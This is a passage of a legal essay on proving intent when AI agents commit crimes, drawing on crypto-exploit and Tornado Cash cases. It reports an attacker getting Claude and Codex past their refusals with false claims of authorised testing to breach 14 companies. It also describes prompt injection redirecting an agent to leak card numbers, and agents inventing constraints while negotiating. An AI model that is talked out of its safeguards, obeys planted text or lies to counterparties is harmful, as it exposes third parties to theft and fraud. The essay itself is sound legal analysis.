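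The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, replied that the case was stronger than the one against Eisenberg. MEV-Boost's specifications described it as designed to stop validators from altering blocks, and its makers had fixed the bug within 24 hours. The bots' owners had testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*, filed by the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, opposed the related idea that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to run it honestly.

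On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. She found that the false fields were not material because the relay never looked at them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". In her view the bait transactions contained no false statement, and she remarked that the brothers had not placed them "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). The laundering charge failed because it depended on the fraud.

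On regulated markets, placing an order can be deceptive. Futures traders commit the crime of spoofing when they place orders they intend to cancel, and in *United States v. Pacilio* (2023) another federal appeals court upheld wire fraud convictions for it. The brothers' bait might have been fraud on an exchange with similar rules.

The headline of Toon's (2026) report on the acquittal, *Code is Law*, goes further than the ruling. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. The brothers cannot be tried again on these charges, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked. It can appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had convicted him, and a reversal would restore that verdict.

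### Medjedovic and the choice of charges

In February 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematics graduate, over two exploits worth about $65 million. The larger was the November 2023 attack on KyberSwap, an exchange that ran on smart contracts. According to the indictment, he used borrowed tokens to push prices to an exact point, then made precisely calculated trades that caused the program to count the same funds twice. He had defended his earlier attack, on Indexed Finance in 2021, as lawful trading.

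Besides wire fraud, the charges include damage to a protected computer under the CFAA, attempted extortion and money laundering. The damage charge fits Medjedovic's alleged method better than it would have fitted Eisenberg's, because KyberSwap's records became wrong, while Mango's software recorded a real price. Prosecutors based the extortion charge on a message to KyberSwap's developers in which Medjedovic allegedly demanded control of the whole operation in return for half of the money. Arguments about what code permits are little help against that charge, because it concerns demands made of people. As far as public records show, he has not stood trial in the United States, so no judge or jury has decided whether either theory works.

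### When one program deceives another

One question prosecutors in an agent case can take from these rulings is whether the agent's message misrepresented anything. A request to borrow against collateral at the market price may contain nothing false, but a request signed with someone else's key implies that the sender is entitled to use it. The Second Circuit drew this line in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a civil case about a hacker who traded on stolen earnings figures. The court called misrepresenting one's identity to get into a computer plainly deceptive, but doubted that exploiting a weakness in the code was, since that might be mere theft.

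The other question is whether the false part of the message could have affected the recipient. With an ordinary program, an expert can test this by running it once with the false value and once with the true one. If the output is the same, a court following Clarke would not find the value material. Her test makes a relay that checks less legally harder to defraud, which is awkward because the brothers' trick worked precisely because the relay did not check.

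Many recipients of agents' messages will also be agents. They differ from the relay because a language model processes the whole message, and any part of it might affect the answer. Suppose an agent falsely tells a hospital's scheduling agent that it represents a doctor, and receives a patient's file. An expert could repeat the exchange 100 times with the false claim and 100 times without it. If the scheduling agent releases the file 70 times with the claim and 5 times without, the claim was clearly capable of influencing it, which is all *Neder* requires.

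Some other countries have fraud laws that cover deceiving a machine. Under section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a device or system even if no human is involved, though the representation must still be untrue or misleading. Section 192B of the New South Wales Crimes Act goes further, defining deception to include causing a computer to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. A court there could convict someone in Eisenberg's position without finding any false statement, but it would have to decide what Mango's users were authorised to do.

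### When a system lets an agent in

A request can be unauthorised even if the computer accepts it. In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet by exploiting bugs in mail and directory software and by guessing passwords. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), partly because he had used the mail and directory software in ways unrelated to its intended function. An agent that exploits a bug to get past a hospital's login is in much the same position. Borrowing through a borrowing function is different, and would probably count as authorised access under *Van Buren* even if the borrower does not intend to repay.

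Prosecutors had trouble with an even simpler machine, the video poker machine. Two gamblers, John Kane and Andre Nestor, won large sums by pressing only buttons that any customer could press, in an order that triggered a bug. Federal prosecutors in Nevada charged them with computer fraud, then abandoned the whole case in 2013.

Agents also raise the question of who can give permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had accessed Facebook without authorisation when it kept entering users' accounts after Facebook had told it in writing to stop, even though the users had consented. But in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court found that collecting data from public pages was probably not unauthorised, even if the site objected. Amazon used the *Power Ventures* argument against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon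 accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, and Perplexity appealed. The dispute is civil, but a written notice to stop would also help a prosecutor, since it gives the operator the knowledge that the Justice Department's policy requires.

### Two ways to take $2 million

An agent could take the $2 million from the lending program discussed earlier by pushing up the token's price and taking the money as a loan. It could also find the program administrator's secret key in a public code archive and use it to withdraw the money. We assume for now that the operator ordered and understood each method, so only the choice of offence is in doubt.

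| Charge | Loan at a manipulated price | Withdrawal with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Weak, since anyone may use the loan function | Strong, since only the key's owner may withdraw |
| Damage | Weak, since the program's records are accurate | Weak for the withdrawal alone; strong if the agent also alters the program |
| Wire fraud | Weak without rules requiring repayment | Fairly strong, since the agent poses as the administrator |
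| Identity fraud | None, since the agent uses nobody's identity | Depends on whether the key identifies an individual |
| Money laundering | Fails unless another listed crime succeeds | Follows if the operator hid the money |

In the stolen key case, the operator's lawyer might say that the program checked only whether the key was valid, and it was. But the program paid because of the key, so the implied claim to be the key's owner was material even under Clarke's approach. The lawyer might also argue that the agent never entered anyone's computer because a blockchain is open to everyone, but a public website is open too, and its administrator's password still protects part of it.

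The identity charge is less certain. Federal law defines a means of identification as a name or number that can identify a specific individual. A key that belongs to a company, or that several employees share, may not qualify, while the key to a customer's personal wallet is more likely to. A prosecutor could omit this charge with little loss, because unauthorised access with intent to defraud already describes the crime.

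For the manipulated loan, the choice of charge depends on the program's published terms. If they require borrowers to repay, prosecutors can argue that the operator lied by borrowing without intending to repay. If they do not mention repayment, the best charge may be manipulation of a commodity's price, which is not in the table, provided that the token or a contract based on it counts as a commodity. That charge concerns the purchases on the outside exchange, where the lending program's code cannot give anyone permission to distort prices. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that in Eisenberg's case the judge let the platform's functions shape what its users could expect from one another, but assessed the trades elsewhere by their effect on the wider market.

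Suppose instead that the operator asked the agent only to earn the best return it could on $800,000. The agent could have chosen either method by itself. The stolen key case would still be easier to describe to a jury, but every charge in the table would depend on what the operator knew and expected.

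## Proving the intent of the person who ran the agent

If an operator ordered a crime, proving intent mostly means finding the order and showing who gave it. Vague orders are harder to use as evidence. Intent is hardest to prove when the operator asked for something lawful and the agent broke the law to get it.

### Orders to commit a crime

Prosecutors can treat the agent as a tool that the operator used to commit the offence directly. If the defence objects that the agent chose its own steps, prosecutors can rely on the rule in 18 U.S.C. 2(b) against willfully causing a crime through others. The official note to the provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, mentions crimes carried out partly through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". Software is plainly an instrumentality, so a court need not decide whether it is enough like a person to be an innocent agent.

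Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), the operator need not have been able to commit the crime alone. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Heyman* (1986), a Merrill Lynch broker was liable over missing reports of cash transactions that the firm's cashiers had a duty to file. An operator who cannot write attack code is likewise guilty "as if he had committed this element himself", in the words of the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))*. But section 2(b) attributes only the act to the operator. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. Gabriel* (1997) that the person who causes the act must also have the state of mind that the underlying offence requires.

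*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies a sixteenth-century English case to agents. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Unaware of the poison, she passed the apple to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, although he had meant to kill his wife and she had handed over the apple. By the same reasoning, an operator who sends an agent to rob one company is just as guilty if it robs another instead.

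A recent civil ruling supports treating the operator as the person who acts. Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August. The court held that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon's site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. In September the court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). During argument one of the judges had asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a wire report on Stockopedia. The court's approach does not depend on the answer, because it attributed the access to a person. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says the hard part is working out which person.

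The ruling may not cover the many agents that run entirely on a host's machines. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* explains that the judges relied on the fact that only the customer's browser, never Perplexity's servers, connected to Amazon.

### How specific the order must be

The session logs recovered from a hijacked server, described earlier, came from the novice who breached at least 14 companies. The researchers believe he was a young man in Addis Ababa. He typed instructions such as "recon this" and let Claude find the weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. On its own, "recon this" proves little, because looking at what a company exposes to the internet is often lawful and security testers do it routinely.

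The rest of the log is much stronger evidence against him. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he usually overcame the agents' reluctance by claiming to be doing authorised security tests. A false claim of permission is good evidence that he knew he needed permission and did not have it. After each successful attack, Claude wrote a report explaining how it had got in and estimating what the data was worth. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* mentions one titled "Goldmine". Someone who has read such a report knows what "recon this" will lead to next time, so the instruction is stronger evidence of intent for later targets than for the first.

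He also asked how to make money from the data, and eventually got a list that included extortion and selling access. Claude and Codex refused only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, mostly at this stage. The logs do not show that he earned anything, but a prosecutor would not need to prove that he did. Obtaining information through unauthorised access is an offence under the CFAA, and doing it for private financial gain raises the maximum sentence for a first offence from one year to five.

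The operator's order has to be specific only about what makes the act criminal, and the agent can choose the victims and the method. In 2025, Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which the operator supplied a file of preferred techniques. The operator intended extortion even though Claude Code decided which data to steal and how to word the threats.

Sometimes an agent does more damage than its operator intended. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet. He had tried to limit how often it copied itself, but he misjudged the rate and it crashed machines across the country. The Second Circuit held that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but the case still suggests that operators who order a break-in may be liable even if they did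 not intend its scale.

The agent may also commit a different kind of crime, such as blackmailing an employee during a break-in the operator ordered. Krook suggests that the operator is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. That test comes from a 1985 decision on English joint enterprise, which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016), so foresight is now only evidence of intent. American law makes conspirators liable for one another's foreseeable crimes, but an operator working alone with software has no co-conspirator.

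### When the operator asked for something lawful

An operator who asked for something lawful may still have known, to a practical certainty, that the agent would commit a crime. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, discusses a similar standard for war crimes, under which a commander who deploys an AI system in conditions where it predictably fails might be guilty.

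Practical certainty is difficult to apply to an agent that misbehaves rarely. Suppose it breaks into something on 1% of its jobs and the operator runs 500 of them. The chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

An operator who runs many jobs can be practically certain that at least one will end in a break-in, even if the chance on any particular job is only 1%. A CFAA charge concerns a particular access, so the 1% chance is the relevant one, and running the agent despite that risk is reckless at most.

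The leading case on willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Lower courts apply the same test in criminal cases.

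Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts may infer awareness when someone puts an agent into a risky setting without running available tests. That goes too far if the operator never thought of testing. *Global-Tech* requires a deliberate step, such as cancelling a test because the early results looked bad, or telling staff to delete the agent's logs unread.

Willful blindness also leaves part of a hacking charge unproved. Section 1030(a)(2) requires intentional access, and Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986. If an operator wants the agent to log in but avoids learning whose password it is using, willful blindness can establish that the operator knew the access was unauthorised. But an operator who never wanted the agent to log in anywhere did not intend any access.

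Conditional intent means intending to commit a crime if it proves necessary. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker's accomplice had carried the gun and threatened the drivers. He testified that the plan was to steal cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The Supreme Court held that this conditional intent satisfied a statute requiring intent to kill or seriously harm. An operator who writes "log in as one of their customers if you have to" is in the same position.

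Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The operator who watched the agent guess passwords last week and runs it again unchanged may well be reckless, but in American hacking law recklessness matters only to the damage caused after an intentional break-in. The Dutch hacking offence also requires intent, but Dutch courts treat a person as intending a result if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of it. The Dutch term for this, *voorwaardelijk opzet*, literally means "conditional intent", although it is closer to recklessness than to the plan in *Holloway*. A reckless operator might therefore be guilty of hacking under Dutch law but not under American law.

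### Four prompts, one break-in

Suppose a company's sales manager uses an agent to find a competitor's prices. The agent guesses a customer's password on the competitor's ordering site and downloads the confidential price list. The manager learns how the agent got the list only afterwards. The table shows what each of four possible prompts could prove about the manager's intent.

| Prompt | Mental state it could support | Offence it could support |
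|---|---|---|
| "Find our rival's public prices" | None | None |
| "Find out what our rival charges its biggest customers" | Recklessness, if the manager knew the prices were secret and had seen the agent guess passwords | No federal hacking offence |
| "Get the price list that only their customers can see" | Knowledge or willful blindness, if the manager knew of no lawful way to get it | Unauthorised access; possibly trade secret theft and wire fraud |
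| "Get the price list, I don't care how" | Conditional intent or recklessness, depending on what the manager meant | Unauthorised access, but only with conditional intent |

The word "public" in the first prompt protects the manager, unless earlier jobs with the same wording had already produced confidential lists. The second prompt does not mention a method, so the manager might have expected the agent to read press reports or ask around. With the third, the manager wanted restricted material, but may have expected the agent to ask a friendly customer for a copy. A prosecutor could rebut that by showing that the customers had already refused the manager's requests for one.

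The fourth prompt could divide a jury. Managers often say "I don't care how" to employees without meaning that they should break the law. But an employee would understand that unspoken limit, and a manager who had seen the agent ignore such limits could not rely on it to do the same. Evidence of what the manager had seen the agent do before the job matters more than the phrase. Intent would be easy to prove if the manager had written "even if you have to hack them". Adding "but stay within the law" would help the manager only if they had reason to think that the agent would obey.

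The agent might instead get the list by telling the competitor's sales desk that it was a customer. Some federal appeals courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as proof of intent to defraud, which would increase the manager's legal risk from the fourth prompt. The courts developed that rule for people who made false statements themselves, and its use against someone whose software made them is untested.

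Experiments can show that agents are prone to lying. Gervais and Nay ran 100 negotiations between AI agents, and the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. An operator who knew this could hardly be surprised when an agent lied. But bluffing about a budget is weak evidence of fraud, because the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Weimert* (2016) that lies about negotiating positions were not material. That holding does not cover lies such as posing as a customer.

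### Evidence that changes the case

Investigators have a good chance of finding the prompts, because coding agents keep logs on the computers where they run. Security researchers at Cisco Talos collected many such logs from criminals' machines for *Keep going bro, you've got this*. The operator's other conduct around the time of the job may matter just as much as the prompts.

Switching off safeguards is suspicious but common. Many programmers let their coding agents work without approval because approving every step is tedious. Removing a specific limit shortly before the agent crossed it is stronger evidence of intent. If the sales manager deleted an instruction not to use other people's passwords, it would be hard to find an innocent reason.

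The more specific a warning is, the more it helps to prove that the operator knew the risk. A message reporting that the agent tried 40 passwords on a supplier's site the day before is much stronger evidence than a news story about rogue agents, provided the prosecution can prove that the operator read the message. Marjorie Knoller's murder conviction, after her dogs killed a neighbour, rested on warnings about those particular dogs.

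A person who lets an agent keep running after the first sign of a crime may intend the crimes that follow. Suppose an agent reports that it has logged in with a customer's password and downloaded this year's records, and the manager replies, "Great, get last year's as well." The manager may not have instructed the first download, but did order the second. A lack of reply would be harder to interpret, because the manager may have been asleep or may have read the message and let the agent continue.

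A person who only failed to supervise an agent may have committed no federal offence, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not criminalise negligent supervision. Arizona law, by contrast, punishes some deaths that result from negligence. Just Security notes that after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who was distracted by a streaming device, but not the company.

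Keeping the profits can be a crime in itself. The English Theft Act 1968 covers a person who comes by property innocently and later keeps it as if they owned it. Many American states have a similar rule for property received by mistake. If an agent asked to earn a good return drains a lending program, its operator may commit theft by keeping the money after learning where it came from. The sales manager faces a comparable risk with the price list, since the federal trade secret statute covers possessing a secret while knowing it was taken without authorisation and intending to profit from it at the owner's expense.

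Federal money laundering charges are less useful here because they require the money to have come from an earlier crime, and there may have been no such crime if no human had a guilty mind when the agent took it.

### When a stranger takes over the agent

The intruder with 14 victims stole his copy of Claude from a software developer's computer and kept other stolen copies in compressed folders. In cases like this, the thief is the operator and the developer is another victim. The hacktivist in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) who used stolen API keys to attack political parties was in the same position.

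A hijacker can also leave the agent where it is and change its instructions by planting text in the web pages and emails it reads, a technique called prompt injection. If someone uses planted text to make a travel company's agent send them customers' card numbers, they have caused the theft through an instrumentality, and section 2(b) applies. The CFAA's main damage offence also covers causing the transmission of "information", which describes planted text fairly well, but prosecutors would have to prove damage.

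Guilty operators will also claim that their agents were hijacked. In 2003 an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. He said that an intruder had taken over his machine with a hidden program. The prosecution's expert found no trace of such a program, but Caffrey argued that it could have deleted itself.

A hijacking defence should be easier to test with an agent, because the agent's log normally includes the text it read. If the agent changed course immediately after reading a strange instruction on a web page, the operator's claim is credible. An expert can test the claim by running the agent repeatedly with and without that page. Investigators would still have to check who wrote the page, since the operator could have planted the instruction as an excuse. An operator who learns of the hijacking and leaves the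 agent running loses most of the benefit of the defence.

### When an agent hires people

Krook's main concern is agents that pay people to do physical work. The website RentAHuman already lets agents post jobs, and one was to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona. In Krook's example, a terrorist's agent hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage, find a large sporting event and get tickets. Each task is legal, and none of the people hired needs to know about the others.

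The law is straightforward if the operator planned the attack. Taskers who don't know the plan are innocent agents in the ordinary human sense, and the operator is as responsible for what they do as Saunders was when his wife unknowingly gave their daughter the apple he had poisoned. A tasker who knows the plan is guilty too, even though the software that hired them cannot stand trial.

Taskers who suspect something are harder to judge. American courts have long dealt with drug couriers who say they never looked in the bag. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who drove a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. A tasker who accepts $500 to carry an unmarked envelope between strangers and deliberately asks nothing takes a similar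 risk, unlike one who buys a backpack for $40.

If neither the operator nor the people the agent hired knew about the crime, nobody is guilty. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has hired people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. If the user then lets the scheme continue, that is a deliberate choice.

### The Random Darknet Shopper

Prosecutors have faced at least one case in which a bot made illegal purchases that no person had chosen. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin. The program bought random items from Agora, a darknet market best known for drugs, and had them sent to a gallery in St. Gallen, which put them on display. Its purchases included counterfeit trainers, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

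The program was much simpler than an agent, since it had no goal and made no plan. But the case is a useful comparison because its operators did not choose the drugs. In January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the local prosecutor's office seized the works. Three months later it dropped the case and returned everything except the ecstasy, which it destroyed.

According to the artists, the prosecutor concluded that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified possessing and exhibiting the pills. The case did not fail for lack of intent. Under Swiss law, a person acts intentionally if they think a result possible and accept it, and the artists had sent the program to a drug market every week. They knew what it had bought by the time they displayed the pills. An operator who cannot show a similar public interest should not expect the same treatment.

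### Proposals to require less than intent

Krook considers the liability of four possible defendants (the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker) in five scenarios: an agent that goes beyond a lawful request, a user who orders a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a chain of agents that instruct one another. Of the 20 resulting outcomes, Krook finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine.

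The gap in liability is in the cases where a human chose to run the agent but did not intend the crime. The count of nine outcomes without liability makes this gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are for the agent, which no court could convict in any scenario. The unidentified user may be guilty, and the problem in that case is identifying them.

Krook proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safety measures. When a risk is common knowledge, Krook would hold users and taskers strictly liable, without proof of a guilty mind. Krook also suggests adapting the English Animals Act 1971, which makes a keeper liable for damage by a dangerous animal, so that a user would be liable for an agent known to be dangerous.

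The offence of bypassing safety measures would have caught the 14-company intruder, but, as Krook recognises, it would also catch researchers who test those measures. Help Net Security notes that thousands of professionals truthfully make the same claim of authorised testing that the intruder made. A narrower offence of lying about permission in order to get an agent to attack someone would not cover those professionals.

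Gervais and Nay prefer recklessness, judged at the moment someone decides to deploy the agent. They would also consider endangerment offences, which punish creating a serious risk even if no harm follows. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would hold the people who design and use AI to objective standards, either reasonable care or strict liability. They argue that rules about intent protect human freedom, and a program has none to protect. But their examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual penalty is money, whereas a criminal prosecution puts the operator's freedom at stake.

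Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* objects that due process generally forbids imprisoning people "without proof of some form of personal blameworthiness", and that missing an agent's error is at worst negligence. Critics also say that recklessness and strict liability standards would both punish operators for what they could not have foreseen.

Recklessness by definition requires the operator to have been aware of the risk, but juries might infer that awareness too easily. After the disclosures of 2026, a prosecutor could argue that everyone knows agents break into computers. Jurors who have just heard about the damage may find that persuasive, even if the agent had done nothing of the kind in a thousand earlier jobs. A statute could reduce this danger by requiring proof that the operator knew of similar conduct by the same agent or had removed a safeguard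 against it. With that limit, a recklessness offence with a lower maximum sentence than intentional hacking seems reasonable.

The objection is much stronger against strict liability. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant said he did not know his rifle could fire automatically. The Supreme Court required proof that he did know, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison and partly because so many people own guns innocently. Many people now use agents innocently too. Under strict liability, an operator who tested the agent, limited its access and read its logs would be as guilty as one who did none of those things.

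## Proving the intent of the person who wrote the software: lessons from crypto mixers

The operator of a criminal agent may be anonymous or living abroad, out of reach of the police. The developer is often much easier to find, so prosecutors may consider charging the developer as well. Courts have examined such charges most closely in cases about crypto mixers. Thieves use mixers heavily, but other people use them to keep their finances private.

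### How mixers work

The simplest kind of mixer holds its customers' money. People who used Bitcoin Fog sent it bitcoin and later received other customers' coins at a new address, minus a fee. Whoever runs such a service can refuse a deposit, keep a record of it or steal it.

Tornado Cash does the same job without anyone holding the money. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched it on the Ethereum blockchain in August 2019. The Court of East Brabant (2024), which tried Pertsev in the Netherlands, described how it works:

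1. A user deposits exactly 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether into a pool, a smart contract that accepts only that amount.
2. The user receives a secret code called a note.
3. Later, the user sends the pool a mathematical proof that they hold an unused note. The proof does not reveal which deposit the note came from.
4. The pool pays the same amount to any address the user chooses.

Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so an observer cannot match a withdrawal to a deposit by its amount. Ethereum also charges a fee for each transaction, and paying it from an old address would link the withdrawal to the user. Users can therefore withdraw through a relayer, a server that pays the fee and deducts it from the withdrawal.

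The protection a mixer gives depends on how many other people use the pool. If a thief makes 10 deposits and honest users make 2, a withdrawal chosen at random has an 83% chance of being the thief's. If honest users make 90, the chance falls to 10%, so honest users protect the thief as well as one another.

At first the founders could change the pools. In May 2020 they made the pools' contracts immutable by setting the address that controlled them to zero. They kept working on the website that gave people easy access to the pools, and on the relayer software. In December 2020 they introduced 10 million voting tokens, called TORN. The founders and a few investors received 30% of them.

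### The sanctions case

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. According to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, OFAC alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The $7 billion was probably closer to the total value of all the funds that had passed through the mixer, including legitimate ones. Dutch investigators traced ether worth $2.2 billion to crime and put this at almost 30% of all the ether deposited, which implies a total of about $7.5 billion.

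Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury Department over its sanctions on the mixer. They argued that immutable contracts are not "property", which is what the sanctions statute allows the government to block, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains. They lost in the district court but won on appeal on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett reasoned for the court that nobody can own the contracts, because nobody can stop anyone else from using them. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. The court also found that the contracts were not a "service", since a service requires human effort. The district judge had compared them to a vending machine, but according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the Fifth Circuit pointed out that a vending machine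 has an owner.

The government did not appeal. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the trial court that the case was moot because OFAC had lifted the sanctions on 21 March. The judge still ruled the sanctions unlawful in April.

The Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash decision settled what the government may sanction, but not whether the people who wrote the contracts had committed a crime. It would help few developers of agents. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) notes that the court left open what happens when someone can still change the contract. An agent almost always runs on a computer that someone owns or through an account that someone pays for, so someone can usually change it.

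### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after OFAC announced the sanctions. On 14 May 2024 the court convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The charge covered 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 thefts. The court also refused to return his Porsche and cryptocurrency worth about €1.9 million, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024).

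Under Dutch law, money laundering includes concealing where criminal property came from or who owns it. The defence argued that only the users had done this. The court disagreed because the pools themselves broke the link between deposit and withdrawal, and a person can conceal property without controlling it.

The court held the founders responsible for what the pools did, since the software worked as they had designed it. They could not use the contracts' permanence as a defence, because they had chosen to make them unchangeable. Handing control to the token holders made no difference, because the founders and a few investors kept substantial influence, few other people voted, and no vote could alter the existing pools.

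Under the Dutch standard of *voorwaardelijk opzet*, it was enough that Pertsev had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the ether was stolen. The evidence included the high share of criminal money in Tornado Cash, chats he took part in about thefts whose proceeds had gone into it, and requests for help from police and victims found on his phone. The three founders had discussed the theft of about $600 million from Axie Infinity, an online game, before almost $450 million of it passed through the pools in April and May 2022.

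Pertsev's lawyers pointed to several precautions, and the court found flaws in each. An optional tool let users prove where their money came from, but a thief would not use it. From April 2022 the website blocked addresses on a sanctions list, but Pertsev admitted knowing beforehand that this would not stop hackers, who could move the money to a new address first. The founders had also obtained legal advice that American financial rules did not require them to add controls, but the court answered that people exempt from compliance rules still may not launder money.

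In *Tornado Cash* (2024), the Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten asks how Pertsev's knowledge relates to his specific acts. That link is the weakest part of the judgment. After May 2020 nobody could stop the pools, so a hacker could have used them in 2022 even if Pertsev had left the project in 2021. The court relied on his continued work, particularly on the relayers, but it found that thieves had used relayers in only two of the 36 thefts. However, one of those two was the Axie Infinity theft, which accounted for about a third of the ether in the charge.

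Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), published by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports the defence, reports that the appeal court had not yet set a hearing date and that supporters hoped for one in 2027. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, says that nobody would raid a car manufacturer's offices because someone used its car to flee a crime. The comparison leaves out the point the court found most important, that Tornado Cash conceals the origin of money whenever it works properly.

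### Storm's trial in New York

American prosecutors charged Roman Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) explains that the trial raised the question of whether developers of privacy software can be criminally liable for what other people do with it. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and deadlocked on the other two.

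Storm's conviction for conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business depended on what he knew about the money, not on whether he had a licence. One part of the statute, 18 U.S.C. 1960, punishes failing to obtain a licence or register. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped their claim that Storm should have registered and relied on another part, which covers transmitting money that the defendant knows came from crime. The conspiracy charge also required an agreement to transmit such money.

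According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*), Tornado Cash's founders paid for important infrastructure, advertised untraceable transfers and withdrew more than $12 million in profits. Storm kept the service running for the Axie Infinity thieves even after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group. The split verdict would make sense if the jurors agreed that Storm knew about the stolen money but disagreed about whether he wanted to help hide it.

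Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard Storm's motion for acquittal in April 2026. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that the prosecutor Ben Arad agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. When Failla asked about merely maintaining it, he appeared to argue that this was a crime, because clean money in the pools helps to hide stolen money, and she told him he had been doing better before he started talking.

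The arithmetic supports Arad, since 90 honest deposits hide a thief better than 2 do. But it shows only the effect of those deposits, and a conspiracy charge requires proof of what Storm intended. If serving honest customers were enough to prove intent, anyone who ran a mixer and knew that a single thief had used it would be guilty.

Arad had a stronger argument about the improvements to Tornado Cash. Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today* reports his view that Storm could have made the service "less hospitable" to criminals, or walked away. Instead, in early 2022, when the founders knew that hackers used the mixer, they introduced a new relayer system that made users harder to trace and increased demand for TORN. Storm's lawyer Brian Klein replied that mixers are legal, so improving one is too, and that Storm had earned nothing from Tornado Cash. That last claim is hard to reconcile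 with the $12 million unless he meant that the founders made money by selling tokens, not by charging users. The judge doubted there was evidence that the founders had designed the improvements to help criminals.

The judge also has to decide whether Manhattan was the right place to try the defendant. She had not ruled by October 2026, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December. The retrial on the deadlocked charges, first set for October, had by then been moved to 26 April 2027.

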